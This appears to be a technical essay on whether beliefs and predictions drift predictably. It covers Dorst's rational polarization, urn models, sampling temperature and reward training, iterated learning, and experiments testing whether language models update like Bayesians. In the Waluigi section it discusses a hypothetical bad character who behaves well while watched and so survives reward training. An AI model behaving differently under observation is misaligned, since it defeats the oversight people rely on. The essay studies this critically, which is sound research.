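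In one of Dorst's examples, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school in 1961. He had no view on whether philosophers could legitimately distinguish analytic truths, which hold by meaning alone, from synthetic ones. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction, while most Harvard students rejected it. Once Cohen chose Oxford, he could predict that he would come to accept it too, though his choice was no evidence that the distinction was legitimate.

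Philosophers call the martingale property of a person's beliefs Reflection. Dorst's smallest counterexample to it has two equally likely situations, good and bad. In the good one, you become certain that you are in it. In the bad one, you learn nothing and stay at 50%. Your belief that you are in the good situation starts at 0.5, but its expected later value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Your new belief is more accurate than the old one in the good situation and equally accurate in the bad one.

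A standard Bayesian will object that learning nothing is itself informative here, because it happens only in the bad situation. Dorst replies that you may be unable to tell that you have learned nothing.

He makes this more realistic with a word search. Haley sees a string such as P_A_ET and has seven seconds to decide whether an English word fits (here, "planet"). A fair coin flip determines whether there is a word. When there is one, she finds it half the time.

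On the standard analysis, Haley learns only whether she found a word. Her probability that there is one goes to 1 if she did and to 1/3 if she didn't. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, as Reflection requires. Dorst thinks she may also be sensitive to whether the string looks like a word, without being sure whether it does. In his model, that raises her rational probability to 2/3 when there is a word she has missed and leaves it at 1/3 when there is none. The average becomes 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 7/12, or about 0.58. Her probability rises by 0.33 on average if there is a word and falls by only 0.17 if there isn't.

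Arguments can work the same way. *Rational polarization and ambiguous evidence* (Dorst, 2021) simulates someone who is 50% confident in a claim and is about to hear an argument for it that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good argument is easier to recognise than a bad one. The person ends up 74% confident if the argument is good and 44% confident if it is bad, so their expected confidence is 59%.

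Dorst's test of rationality is that, for any decision, you should expect to choose at least as well with your updated opinion as with your present one. He proves that if rational people are always certain which opinions are rational, the updates that pass this test are exactly those that satisfy Reflection. But any ambiguous update that passes the test violates Reflection.

He also ran an experiment in which some participants got a solvable string when a coin landed heads and others got one when it landed tails. After four searches, each with its own coin, average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Two comparison groups saw marbles drawn from urns, where one colour was also much stronger evidence than the other but was easy to interpret. Those groups moved apart less. The results support the prediction about what people do, but they are weaker evidence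 that doing it is rational, since people who lower their confidence too little after a failed search would also split in this way.

Dorst concedes that his full test rules out confidently predicting a large shift. If Haley were 90% sure of ending up at least 90% confident in something, she would already have to be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confident in it. To allow larger shifts, he weakens the test so that an update only has to improve her decisions about a question she cares about. The weaker test allows her to forget the letter strings between searches. A long series of searches can then make her nearly certain that most of the coins landed heads, and each search looks worthwhile when she starts it.

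### Objections to Dorst

Other philosophers had already treated an expected shift in belief as a sign that something was wrong. In *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow argues that nobody can deliberately set up an inquiry that they expect to favour one answer. He takes this as strong support for a principle that Dorst rejects, namely that we have access to what our evidence is.

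*Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) gives an example of what can go wrong without that access. You want to believe that you are popular, and your present probability is 1/3. A friend who knows the truth hides a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise under cup 1 or cup 3 at random. The friend then shows you an empty cup, but never cup 2. If all you learn is "not under cup 1" or "not under cup 3", conditioning on it raises your probability of being popular to 1/2 in either case. Repeating the game raises it to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, whether or not you are popular. If you also take into account how your friend chose which cup to show, you stay at 1/3.

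Gallow calls this self-delusion and says that ruling it out is non-negotiable. He lets people be unsure what their evidence is, but replaces ordinary conditioning with an update rule that satisfies Reflection. The cup game doesn't refute Dorst directly, because it fails Dorst's test. You now expect a guaranteed move from 1/3 to 1/2 to make you less accurate, whereas Haley's confidence falls when there is no word. To refute Dorst, Gallow must also claim that an update is biased even if it raises your belief only on average, which Dorst denies.

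The LessWrong essay *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes the word-search example. It argues that whether Haley notices that the string looks like a word is an observation like any other. If she had a prior over every combination of observations and answers, the ambiguity would disappear and Reflection would hold. The essay accepts that real people can't maintain such a prior, and concludes that their predictable shifts show where their rationality falls short. I think this is the right account of an ideal Bayesian, but it leaves open what someone with limited time and memory ought to believe.

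A commenter on the essay proposes a way to make a guaranteed profit from the drift, but it requires a trade that Haley has no reason to make. The commenter would buy a bet on heads now for $0.50 and also buy, at today's expectation of its later price, the right to a bet on tails. If Haley expects to be 52% confident in heads later, the second bet costs $0.48, and the pair costs $0.98 for a certain $1. But Haley thinks today that the coin is fair, so a bet that pays $1 on tails is worth $0.50 to her, more than the $0.48 she would receive. The argument works only if she already treats her expected future opinion as her present one, as Reflection requires.

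When a language model samples its own text, the probabilities that its predictions imply for a fixed claim still cannot drift, whether or not the model counts as rational. The dispute matters more for beliefs that researchers measure in other ways. A network does a limited amount of computation per word, so it could miss a clue in plain view, as Haley misses a word. If a researcher interrupts the text to ask the model who is speaking, the answer comes from a separate computation, and a series of these answers could drift as Haley's confidence does.

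### Prediction without the martingale condition

Predictive resampling normally requires the predictions to form a martingale. Many useful predictors don't meet this condition, so statisticians have a practical reason to relax it. Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, ask how far predictions can depart from the condition while the method still works.

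One of their examples forecasts each observation with a normal distribution of variance 1, centred on the average so far. After ten observations, the next draw will move the centre by 1/11 of the distance between them. The centre is equally likely to move up or down by any given amount, so it is a martingale. The forecast as a whole isn't, because uncertainty about where the centre will be raises the variance of the observation after next to 1 + 1/121. Extreme values therefore become a little more likely, on average, than the current forecast implies.

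Battiston and Cappello limit the expected change in any probability in the forecast at each step. The limit must allow both increases and decreases, because an event can't become less likely without its opposite becoming more likely. They prove that if the expected limits have a finite sum over all future steps, the predictions still converge with probability one, and the data become approximately exchangeable in the long run. In the normal example, the departures shrink like 1/n², which is fast enough to meet this condition.

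They give up the equality between the current prediction and the expected final one, so the predictions can be biased estimates of their own limit. Some standard tools also no longer apply, including the central limit theorems that statisticians use to build approximate intervals.

Giving up the martingale property allows the use of kernel estimators, which replace each observation with a small smooth hump and average the humps. Any smoothing breaks the property because the method smooths its own simulated data again. In simulations with 200 observations per data set, the 95% bands from the Gaussian-kernel method contained the true distribution at a median of 77% of the points checked, compared with 54% for a martingale method and 93% for a standard Bayesian mixture model. So losing the martingale property didn't ruin accuracy, although the kernel method's bands were still too narrow.

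Convergence is a much weaker guarantee than staying near the starting point. The good character who turns bad with probability 0.02 a turn is an example, if each turn's words depend only on whether the character is good or bad at the time. The expected falls in the belief that the character is good are 0.02, then 0.0196, and so on, adding up to 1. The expected changes in the word predictions can't add up to more than 1, so Battiston and Cappello's condition holds. The predictions therefore converge, but in every run they converge to those for the bad character.

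## Faults that push belief in one direction

When a language model samples its own text, its forecast of how the text will end doesn't drift on average, so it cannot fail this version of the martingale test, even if it does nothing like Bayesian inference. For example, a badly trained model might turn every narrator into a villain by page ten. Every story then goes the same way, but the model's forecast of a villain on page ten is 100% before the first word and stays at 100%.

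To find the fault, a researcher has to measure something else. One option is to compare successive predictions. Suppose a model has written 20 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 0.60 on flip 21. For a Bayesian who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, the prediction for flip 22 must also average 0.60 over the possible results of flip 21. If the model's prediction averages 0.62, its predictions are inconsistent with a fixed bias. The other option is to use an observer posterior, which is the probability that an outside model or classifier assigns to each possible speaker given the generated text. The observer has its own list of speakers and its own probabilities for their words, which may differ from the probabilities that produced the text.

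### Sampling from the wrong probabilities

Suppose the observer expects the next word x with probability p(x), but the model produces it with probability q(x). On reading x, the observer multiplies its belief in speaker s by p(x | s) / p(x). Averaged over the words that the model really produces, the new belief is:

P(s) × sum over x of q(x) × p(x | s) / p(x)

If q equalled p, the sum would be 1 and the average would stay where it was. Subtracting that case leaves the drift:

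expected change in P(s) = P(s) × sum over x of (q(x) − p(x)) × p(x | s) / p(x)

The ratio at the end is how often s uses the word divided by how often the observer expects it from the mixture of all speakers. Belief in s therefore drifts upwards when the model overproduces words typical of s.

In the A/B example, where A uses the marker word 80% of the time and B 30%, the observer expects the word with probability 0.60. If the model produces it with probability 0.70, the expected change in belief in A is 0.6 × (0.10 × 0.8 / 0.6 − 0.10 × 0.2 / 0.4) = 0.05. Expected belief in A rises from 0.60 to 0.65, and expected belief in B falls by the same amount.

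Some mismatches cause no drift. For example, a model might use too many commas. If all the speakers use commas equally often, and the extra commas lower the probability of all other words by the same proportion, the terms in the sum cancel.

The size of the mismatch also limits the drift. In one step, average belief can't move by more than half the sum of the absolute differences between q and p, which is 0.10 in this example. To move the average by 0.5 over 100 words, the mismatch measured this way has to average at least half a percentage point per word. An error that small is hard to notice in any single prediction, so a model that looks well calibrated word by word could still drift a long way over a page.

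If the software keeps adding 10 percentage points to the marker's predicted probability while the observer uses the original predictions, average belief in A rises at every step, and more than 65% of runs end with A. Some runs still end with B. Once the observer is nearly sure of B, it expects the marker 30% of the time and sees it 40% of the time, but the odds on A would grow only if the marker appeared more than about 56% of the time. If the software added more than about 26 points, the marker would appear more than 56% of the time even when the observer was nearly sure of B, and every run would end with A.

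Software often distorts the probabilities deliberately. A setting called temperature does not change them at 1, but below 1 it raises the high probabilities and lowers the low ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This turns 0.60 into 0.69, which is almost the distortion in the example. If the marker's probability had started below one half, the same setting would have pushed belief towards B, because it would have lowered that probability, for instance from 0.40 to 0.31.

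Low temperature also favours speakers with repetitive habits. Suppose one speaker always opens with the same word, another chooses evenly among 100 different words, and each has a prior of one half. The repeated word then has a probability of 0.5, and each of the others 0.005. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities raises the repeated word to 0.99, so the repetitive speaker wins almost every run. With a prior of only 0.1, that speaker would still win 55% of the time. Post-trained models are usually close to certain about the Assistant's next word, so a low temperature could favour the Assistant over more varied characters for this reason alone.

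Nucleus sampling, another common setting, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%, and drops the rest. If a villain persona has a probability of 4% and its opening words are all less likely than any other persona's, those words are never sampled. An observer that knows the original probabilities will then lower its belief in the villain from 4% to 0 in every run.

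### Lock-in and attraction

The formula covers one step. What happens over thousands of steps depends on how the distortion changes as the text grows, and a generalised urn shows this well. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews a model in which the chance that the next ball is red is any function f of the present red share x. In an urn with n balls, the expected change in the share is:

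(f(x) − x) / (n + 1)

The ordinary Pólya urn has f(x) = x, so the expected change is always zero. For any other continuous f, the share still settles at a value where f(x) = x. Such a value attracts the share if f(x) > x just to its left and f(x) < x just to its right, and repels it if both inequalities are reversed.

For a language model, x could be the proportion of sarcastic sentences so far, and f(x) the probability that the next one is sarcastic. A researcher can measure f by giving the model texts with different proportions and recording its predictions.

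Applying a temperature of 0.5 to a Pólya urn gives f(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²), which exaggerates whichever colour is ahead. An urn with three red balls and one blue then draws red with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75, and the expected red share after one draw is 0.78. With one red ball and three blue, the expected red share falls from 0.25 to 0.22. With equal numbers there is no drift, though every run still ends up almost entirely in one colour. In this pattern, called lock-in, the average moves away from the middle in a direction that depends on the start.

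The rule f(x) = 0.9x + 0.08 amounts to drawing from the urn 90% of the time and otherwise tossing a coin that gives red with probability 0.8. It is an example of attraction, because f(x) = x only at x = 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8, so every urn moves toward a red share of 0.8. The table gives f(x) − x for each rule, and a positive number means that the red share tends to rise.

| Red share now | Pólya urn | Lock-in | Attraction |
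|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.141 | +0.060 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | +0.030 |
| 0.80 | 0 | +0.141 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | +0.047 | −0.015 |

Starting the model from several shares therefore distinguishes the two faults, whereas using a single starting share might not. For example, if the share starts at 0.5, attraction raises the average and lock-in does not change it, but if it starts at 0.6, both would raise the average.

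Attraction can be very slow. With this rule, the average gap between the share and 0.8 shrinks like n to the power −0.1, so the urn has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. If the urn has two reds among ten balls, the average share of red will still be only about 0.5 when it holds 10,000. An experimenter who stopped after 100 draws could easily conclude that the starting mix determined the outcome.

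A Bayesian's prior has less influence as evidence accumulates, so it would not produce the steady pull towards 0.8. A prior worth ten balls accounts for half of the prediction after ten observations and about 1% of it after 1,000. In the attracting urn, the fixed coin accounts for 10% of the prediction however much evidence there is. A model that kept sliding back to its default character at a constant rate, despite a long text in another voice, would be behaving like this urn and not like a Bayesian with a strong prior.

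Lock-in and attraction can also occur together. In one of Franchini's examples, each new customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers which of two products they bought, and follows the majority with probability p. If p is below 5/6, the market settles at an even split. Above 5/6, the even split becomes unstable and there are two attracting shares. At p = 0.9, these are about 85% and 15%, so one product dominates without driving out the other. Which one dominates depends on chance and the starting shares.

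A small bias in what enters the record can also decide the outcome of an ordinary Pólya urn. Suppose software discards 2% of the new blue balls and none of the red ones. Red eventually fills almost the whole urn, whatever mix of the two colours it starts with. The change is slow, since a thousandfold growth of a large urn raises the odds on red by only about 15%. The same bias hardly matters in the A/B example, where belief soon settles on one of two very different speakers. The urn has a speaker for every possible rate of red, so belief can always shift to a slightly redder one. Small biases therefore affect traits that come in degrees, such as warmth or sarcasm, more than they affect a choice between sharply different characters.

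Filters can also reduce errors. Franchini considers a growing memory in which a candidate item is wrong with probability 0.08 plus 0.75 times the proportion of stored items that are wrong. With no filter, errors settle at 32% of the memory. A filter that lets in 90% of correct items and 20% of wrong ones brings this down to about 2%.

### Counting the same words twice

Many people who worry about self-reinforcing personas have a different fault in mind, in which a model gives its own words too much weight. Suppose it updates on every word it writes as though the word had appeared twice. In the A/B example, a marker then raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.914 instead of the correct 0.8, and any other word lowers it to 0.109 instead of 0.3. The average after one word is 0.60 × 0.914 + 0.40 × 0.109 = 0.592, which is less than one percentage point below 0.6 despite the large error in each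 update.

Double counting has a much bigger effect on how quickly runs settle on one speaker. After five words, 88% of runs have one speaker at a probability of 95% or more, compared with 67% under correct updating. The faster settling doesn't favour any particular character, and the average probability of A at that point is 0.584.

A model that counts the evidence from its own words twice still drifts somewhat, because it counts its prior only once. This gives the prior half its proper weight relative to the evidence, so the average probability of a strong favourite falls. If A starts at 0.9, the average falls to about 0.82 within four words. A chatbot with this fault would therefore leave the Assistant persona too often, and in most of the remaining runs it would become confident in the Assistant too quickly. A researcher who saw only the departures might attribute them to a pull towards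 some other character, but the same fault would raise the Assistant's average probability in a conversation where it started as the less likely character.

### Training on rewards

When a model is trained on prediction, the posterior predictive has the lowest expected penalty, which is a reason to expect q to be close to p. That reason doesn't apply to training on rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's replies, another network learns to predict the scores, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores reflect how much people like a reply, regardless of how often such a reply would occur in real text.

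Many developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier predictions. The ideal compromise between reward and penalty multiplies each text's old probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the graders' taste multiplies the odds of the marker word by 1.56, its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.70. An observer who still expects the original speakers will then see belief in A drift up to 0.65, as before.

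An observer who knew exactly what the training had done would see no drift. The reweighted distribution is still a mixture of speakers, but each speaker's habits and prior probability have changed. If graders like politeness, every speaker becomes more polite, and speakers who were already polite become more likely. An observer who still assumes the old habits and priors can therefore see directional drift in the same transcripts.

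Updating the list helps less if the reward favours a change of character, such as conversations that start formally and become warmer. Even an observer with the correct list would then, on average, become more confident that "the speaker is warm now".

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argues that reward training cannot remove a bad character who behaves well while people are watching, because his replies earn the same scores as a good character's. The formula supports this in the ideal case, where rewards multiply the probabilities of two characters who write the same things in training by the same factor, leaving the odds between them unchanged. But unchanged odds don't cause drift, so the model must have some further fault if the bad character is to take over every long conversation, as the essay claims he will.

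### Limited memory and the Waluigi dispute

Commenters on the essay suggested limited memory as a possible fault of this kind. In their counterexample, Luigi always says A, and Waluigi says A or B with equal chance. Each A doubles the odds on Luigi, and only half of all runs ever produce a B. By the tenth letter, 49.95% of all runs have already produced one.

The calculation holds only if the model conditions on every earlier A. One commenter therefore imagined a model that conditions on only the last ten letters, and a Waluigi who says only B after his first B. The window never holds more than ten As, so the probability of Waluigi never drops below 1/1025 and the chance of a B never drops below 1 in 2,050. Of the runs that begin with ten As, 37% are still free of Bs after another 2,050 letters, and fewer than 1% after another 10,000. Once a B appears, every later letter is also B, because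 Luigi never says B and this Waluigi never goes back to A.

An observer with a perfect memory would see the average probability of Waluigi rise from 50% to 100%, but the window-limited model's forecast of an eventual collapse is 100% throughout.

So the reply rescues the essay's conclusion, but forgetting alone is not enough. Suppose Waluigi goes on choosing between A and B with equal chance after his first B, as in the original example. He will eventually say ten As in a row by luck, after 2,046 letters on average. The window then contains none of the earlier Bs, and the model again gives Luigi a probability close to 1. It stays in that state until the next B, which takes 2,050 letters on average. Over a very long text, the model switches back and forth and spends about half its time in each state, which matches the prior. The one-way collapse comes from the assumption that Waluigi changes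 permanently and Luigi never does.

That assumption has some support in fiction, where heroes who turn out to be villains seem to be more common than villains who turn out to be heroes. But good characters sometimes pretend to be bad, so a rude line doesn't reduce the probability of a good character to zero. The discussion also described traps unrelated to villains, such as repeating one word forever. A model that is going to get stuck may fall into one of these before it gets stuck as a villain.

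With a window of 100 letters instead of ten, the average wait for a B from a full window of As would be more than 10³⁰ letters. So forgetting text that has left the window can't explain why a chatbot would change character within a few exchanges. One commenter noted that the changes seemed to come sooner than expected from the size of the window.

A more plausible fault is that the network makes poor use of text still in its window. Adding up hundreds of small signs that a character is good may be harder than detecting one clear sign that he is bad. The result would be the same as with a short window. If the network never gives B a probability below 1 in 10,000, almost every text of 100,000 letters will contain a B. Whether real networks have such a minimum is an empirical question.

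### Chains of learners

A chain of learners forgets even more, because each learner sees only what the previous one produced. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, used such chains to study how languages change as people learn them from earlier learners, a process called iterated learning. Each learner has the same prior over languages, hears some sentences, computes the posterior, draws one language from it and uses that language to produce sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the distribution of languages in the chain converges to the prior, whatever language came first.

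The A/B example shows why. Let the first learner be A and say one word to the next. That word is the marker with probability 0.8, which leads the next learner to become A with probability 0.8. Otherwise the next learner becomes A with probability 0.3. The chance that the second learner is A is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If the first learner had been B, the chance would have been 0.45. In general, if a learner is A with probability a, the next is A with probability:

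0.45 + 0.25a

If A starts out certain, its probability goes 1, 0.70, 0.625, 0.606, and on towards 0.6. At 0.6 it stays there, because 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.6. The same thing happens for any set of speakers. If the probabilities for a learner's speaker match the prior, then the speaker and the words together have exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule assumes, so drawing a new speaker from the posterior gives the prior back.

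Here the chain drifts steadily away from A even though every learner is a perfect Bayesian. The martingale property applies to a single belief updated on more and more words, but each new learner in the chain starts again from the prior and sees only the latest message. Longer messages slow the drift. With two words per message, each step removes 60% of the remaining gap between a and 0.6, compared with 75% for one word.

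The learners also have to sample from the posterior. If they pick the likeliest speaker instead, the next learner becomes A whenever either word of a two-word message is the marker. An A is then followed by another A with probability 0.96, and a B is followed by an A with probability 0.51. In the long run, 93% of learners are A, although the prior probability of A is only 60%.

When a conversation grows too long, some programs replace the early part with a short summary and have the model continue from there, which makes the conversation something like a chain. If the summary records the facts but not the voice, much of the evidence about the speaker is lost and the prior regains its influence. If a character kept drifting back to the default after each summary, that would be consistent with correct inference from incomplete text.

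### Testing chains on language models

If a language model samples from its posterior, a chain of separate prompts should reveal its prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4. They told the model how many of ten coin flips were heads and asked it how many heads to expect in another 100. They then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted rate and put the result into a fresh prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at a temperature of 1. By the end, most predicted rates were close to 0 or 1, a pattern psychologists have also found in people.

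Under GPT-4's prior, taken literally, most coins nearly always land on the same side. Results in other tasks were more plausible. In one, the researchers gave the model a man's age, asked for his lifespan, drew a new age at random between 1 and that answer, and repeated the process. The chains settled within about two rounds, and the most common answers matched those of human participants.

Zhu and Griffiths also used one of the priors they had recovered, for the strength of causes, to predict new judgements from GPT-4. For causes that produce an effect, its predictions correlated at 0.86 with the model's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, its correlation was higher than the uniform prior's, at 0.79 against 0.72, but its average error was slightly larger. This is weak evidence that the chains had found the right prior. The researchers acknowledge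 that the method depends on the model behaving as an approximate Bayesian.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation of the coin result. Suppose the model repeats the rate it has seen, answering 70 out of 100 after seeing 7 out of 10. Random variation in the simulated flips then makes the rate wander until it reaches 0 or 1, where it has to stay. The average across chains doesn't change, because the expected number of heads in each round equals the number in the previous round. A chain that starts at 7 out of 10 therefore ends at all heads with probability 0.7. A model with no prior can thus produce final answers that look like they came from a prior favouring extreme coins.

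This copying process is a martingale, and every run of it settles, as the theory predicts for a Bayesian. A model can therefore pass the martingale test and show concentration without doing Bayesian inference. With ten flips a round, copying shrinks the average of rate × (1 − rate) by a tenth each round. Starting from a fair coin, that average falls from 0.25 to 0.07 in 12 rounds, so copying alone would have taken the chains in the original experiment most of the way to the extremes.

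To tell the two explanations apart, Cui and Yu ran six models at a temperature of 1, starting each with 0 to 10 heads. The starting number should affect where a chain ends up if the model is copying, but not if it is sampling from a posterior. GPT-4o-mini's chance of ending at all heads rose with the starting number, close to the line that copying predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each reached the same distribution from every start. The distributions for the two Claude models centred on a fair coin, and the one for the Llama model favoured low rates.

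GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads from every start, and the cause seems to be a small quirk. The model avoids predicting zero heads, so a chain that reaches that end can leave again, but a chain that reaches all heads stays there. Combined with nearly faithful copying, this one odd response was enough to move every chain to the same end. Someone who looked only at the final answers might have inferred that the model strongly believed in two-headed coins. Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google, tends to avoid all heads instead.

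On the lifespan task, the start of the sequence stopped affecting the output of all six models, including those that had behaved like copiers on the coin task. So how a model updates can depend on the question, and passing on one task doesn't mean a model will pass on another.

A chain that forgets its start is also weaker evidence of posterior sampling than it seems. Learners who always choose the most likely speaker forget the start too, and in the A/B chain they settle at 93% instead of the true prior of 60%. An urn with a fixed attraction would do the same. Cui and Yu argue that convergence from every start usually indicates that the model has some kind of prior. They may be right, but a researcher who takes the chain's long-run result as the prior still has to assume that the model samples from its posterior. Their test is more reliable for ruling out posterior sampling, because a chain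 whose long-run result depends on the start isn't the posterior sampling that Zhu and Griffiths assumed.

Other researchers have built chains by retraining. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues analyse language models that learn from each other's output as iterated learners. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) write in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* that this analysis proves repeated self-training amplifies the models' existing biases at every generation.

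Guo, Wu and Yiu ran ten generations on two open-weight models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. At each generation they trained the original model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation and had it write the next 50,000. Restarting from the original gave every learner the same starting biases, as in the theory. They scored how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so an experiment stopped after three generations would have shown drift in the wrong direction. When they started from artificially regular text, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33.

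Guo and colleagues interpret the rise and fall as a sign of cultural evolution, in which learners first make a language more regular and then lose its ability to express distinctions. But by default they sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with nucleus sampling at 95%, so each generation underproduced rare words and constructions before the next one learned from it. Some of the loss would have occurred even if every learner had copied its training text perfectly. Retraining also changes the network, so the experiment is better evidence about models trained on their own output than about speaker inference within a text.

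## Controlled tests of whether models update like Bayesians

Tests within a single text avoid that complication because the network stays the same while the text grows. The simplest tests give a model some data whose order doesn't matter and have it generate more. If the model predicts as an exact Bayesian would, the data it generates should look the same on average near the start and near the end.

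### Coins, measurements and patient records

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran tests like this on six models, all from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4. In the simplest test, they told the model it would see independent tosses of a coin that lands on 1 with an unknown probability, then listed 20, 50 or 100 tosses of a coin whose real probability was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The model continued the list until it had written half or twice as many tosses as it had seen. They collected 200 continuations for each setting, shuffling the observed tosses each time.

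They computed two statistics from the new tosses. The first is the proportion of 1s in the first half of the continuation minus the proportion in the second half, so a negative value means that 1s became more common. The second is the difference between how often a 1 was followed by another 1 on the next toss and how often it was followed by one a few tosses later. If the model treats the coin as having a fixed bias, both should average zero. The second statistic can detect faults that the first misses. For example, a model that avoids long streaks could keep the share of 1s steady and still follow a 1 with another 1 too rarely.

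The statistics won't be exactly zero in any real sample because of chance, so Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure 300 times on an exact Bayesian that started by treating every bias as equally likely. They counted a model as deviating if its statistic fell outside the range that covered 95% of these simulations.

With 50 observed tosses and 25 new ones, most models stayed inside the range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 new tosses, deviations became more frequent.

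Part of that contrast arises because the test is less sensitive on short runs. For a fair coin, 200 runs of 25 tosses give 2,500 tosses in each half, and chance alone can make the halves differ by nearly 3 percentage points. With 100 tosses per run, the margin is about 1.4 points. A steady rise of 0.16 points per toss would separate the halves of a 25-toss run by only 2 points, which the test would usually miss, but the same rise would add up to 16 points over 100 tosses. So near-agreement between the halves of short runs is weak evidence that a model won't drift over a page.

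Falck and colleagues also had the two models they could run themselves, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, extend 100 tosses by another 1,000. The deviations became more severe, and the share of 1s kept rising. This is directional drift, since the models received no new information about the coin. Lock-in would have lowered the share for a coin with few 1s, so a consistent rise looks more like attraction to a high share of 1s. Falck and colleagues call such changes "introspective hallucinations", because the model's predictions change based only on its own output.

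They don't base their conclusions on these long runs because they thought accumulated small failures would make the Bayesian hypothesis too easy to refute. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each toss, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. They therefore kept most runs short and removed outlying ones before computing the statistics. This is a fair test of whether a model is roughly Bayesian, but persona drift is mostly a concern in long texts, where accumulated failures matter most. Failures also have to tend in one direction to move the average, which a count of failures doesn't show.

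The models did worse on the other two kinds of data. In one test, the numbers came from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. When the true mean was −1 and the models saw 100 numbers and wrote 50 more, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. But the numbers GPT-3.5 wrote had a variance of only 0.71, and a Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 and is unsure of the mean must produce numbers with a variance above 1. In the other test, the data were patient records that listed whether each person had a fever and a disease, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated.

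Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, by estimating the coin's bias from each continuation and recording the spread of the estimates. For an ordinary Bayesian model, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread. The spread shrank more slowly than this for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. So a model's uncertainty can shrink at the wrong rate even in the setting where its average prediction holds up best.

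GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only two models with instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. This suggests that post-training makes models less Bayesian, but other differences could also explain the result. For example, Falck and colleagues could reach GPT-4 only through a chat interface, so they had to request one toss at a time and paste it into the user's message. After they fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses, it came a little closer to the Bayesian reference but still failed some checks.

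### Does the order of the data explain the failures?

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, replied that the failures come from positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the text. It can change a transformer's predictions when the same tosses come in a different order, whereas a Bayesian who knows that the tosses are independent would ignore the order. They argue that a transformer is close to Bayesian when its predictions are averaged over all orderings of the data, though not for any single ordering. They predict that the violations shrink in proportion to log(n) / n after n examples, and they report that GPT-3 follows this pattern.

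The argument explains why order matters to a transformer, but it doesn't explain drift. Chlon and colleagues treat the martingale property as equivalent to giving the same prediction for every ordering, but the two conditions are different. For example, suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue. After the first draw, you return the ball with one more of its colour, and after the second you return it with two more. Drawing red and then blue leaves two red balls out of five, while drawing blue and then red leaves three. The order matters, but the expected share of red after each draw equals the share before it, because the probability of adding red balls is the current share of red. A model that gives extra weight to recent text can therefore satisfy the martingale property.

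A process can also drift when the order of past draws has no effect on the next one. For example, the average share in the previous section's attracting urn, which tosses a fixed coin 10% of the time, drifts towards 0.8.

Chlon and colleagues' measure of violation has a similar problem. It tracks the change in a model's expected log probability for the next item, which changes for an exact Bayesian too. In a Pólya urn with three red balls and one blue, the expected log probability is −0.81 bits before a draw, −0.72 after a red ball and −0.97 after a blue one. They also expect violations between 0.2 and 0.4 for 10 to 100 examples, which is hard to reconcile with the formula because log(n) / n falls fivefold over that range.

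In the earlier tests, Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed data before each run. Their statistics therefore already averaged over many orderings of the prompt, and the models still showed deviations. The deviations also grew as the text became longer, whereas violations should shrink according to the formula. "Expectation" in the title refers to an average over orderings of the same data, but the martingale property concerns an average over what the model might write next.

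Some of Chlon and colleagues' experiments are still useful. They trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses, with four standard positional encodings and with none. The order of the tosses slightly affected the predictions with any of the four encodings and had no effect without one. They also altered the position signals inside Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so that each example in the prompt appeared to start at the same position. This reduced the variance between orderings by a factor of about 21 and made the predictions only slightly worse. The same change badly hurt performance in a control task where the first example carried special meaning. Sensitivity to order can therefore be unwanted in one task and necessary in another. A conversation is closer to the control task, because it matters who spoke last.

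Chlon and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, averaged over orderings, with those of an exact Bayesian. The gap between them, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.011 bits after four coin tosses and 0.002 bits after 256. They conclude that such models can predict nearly as well as a Bayesian without being Bayesian.

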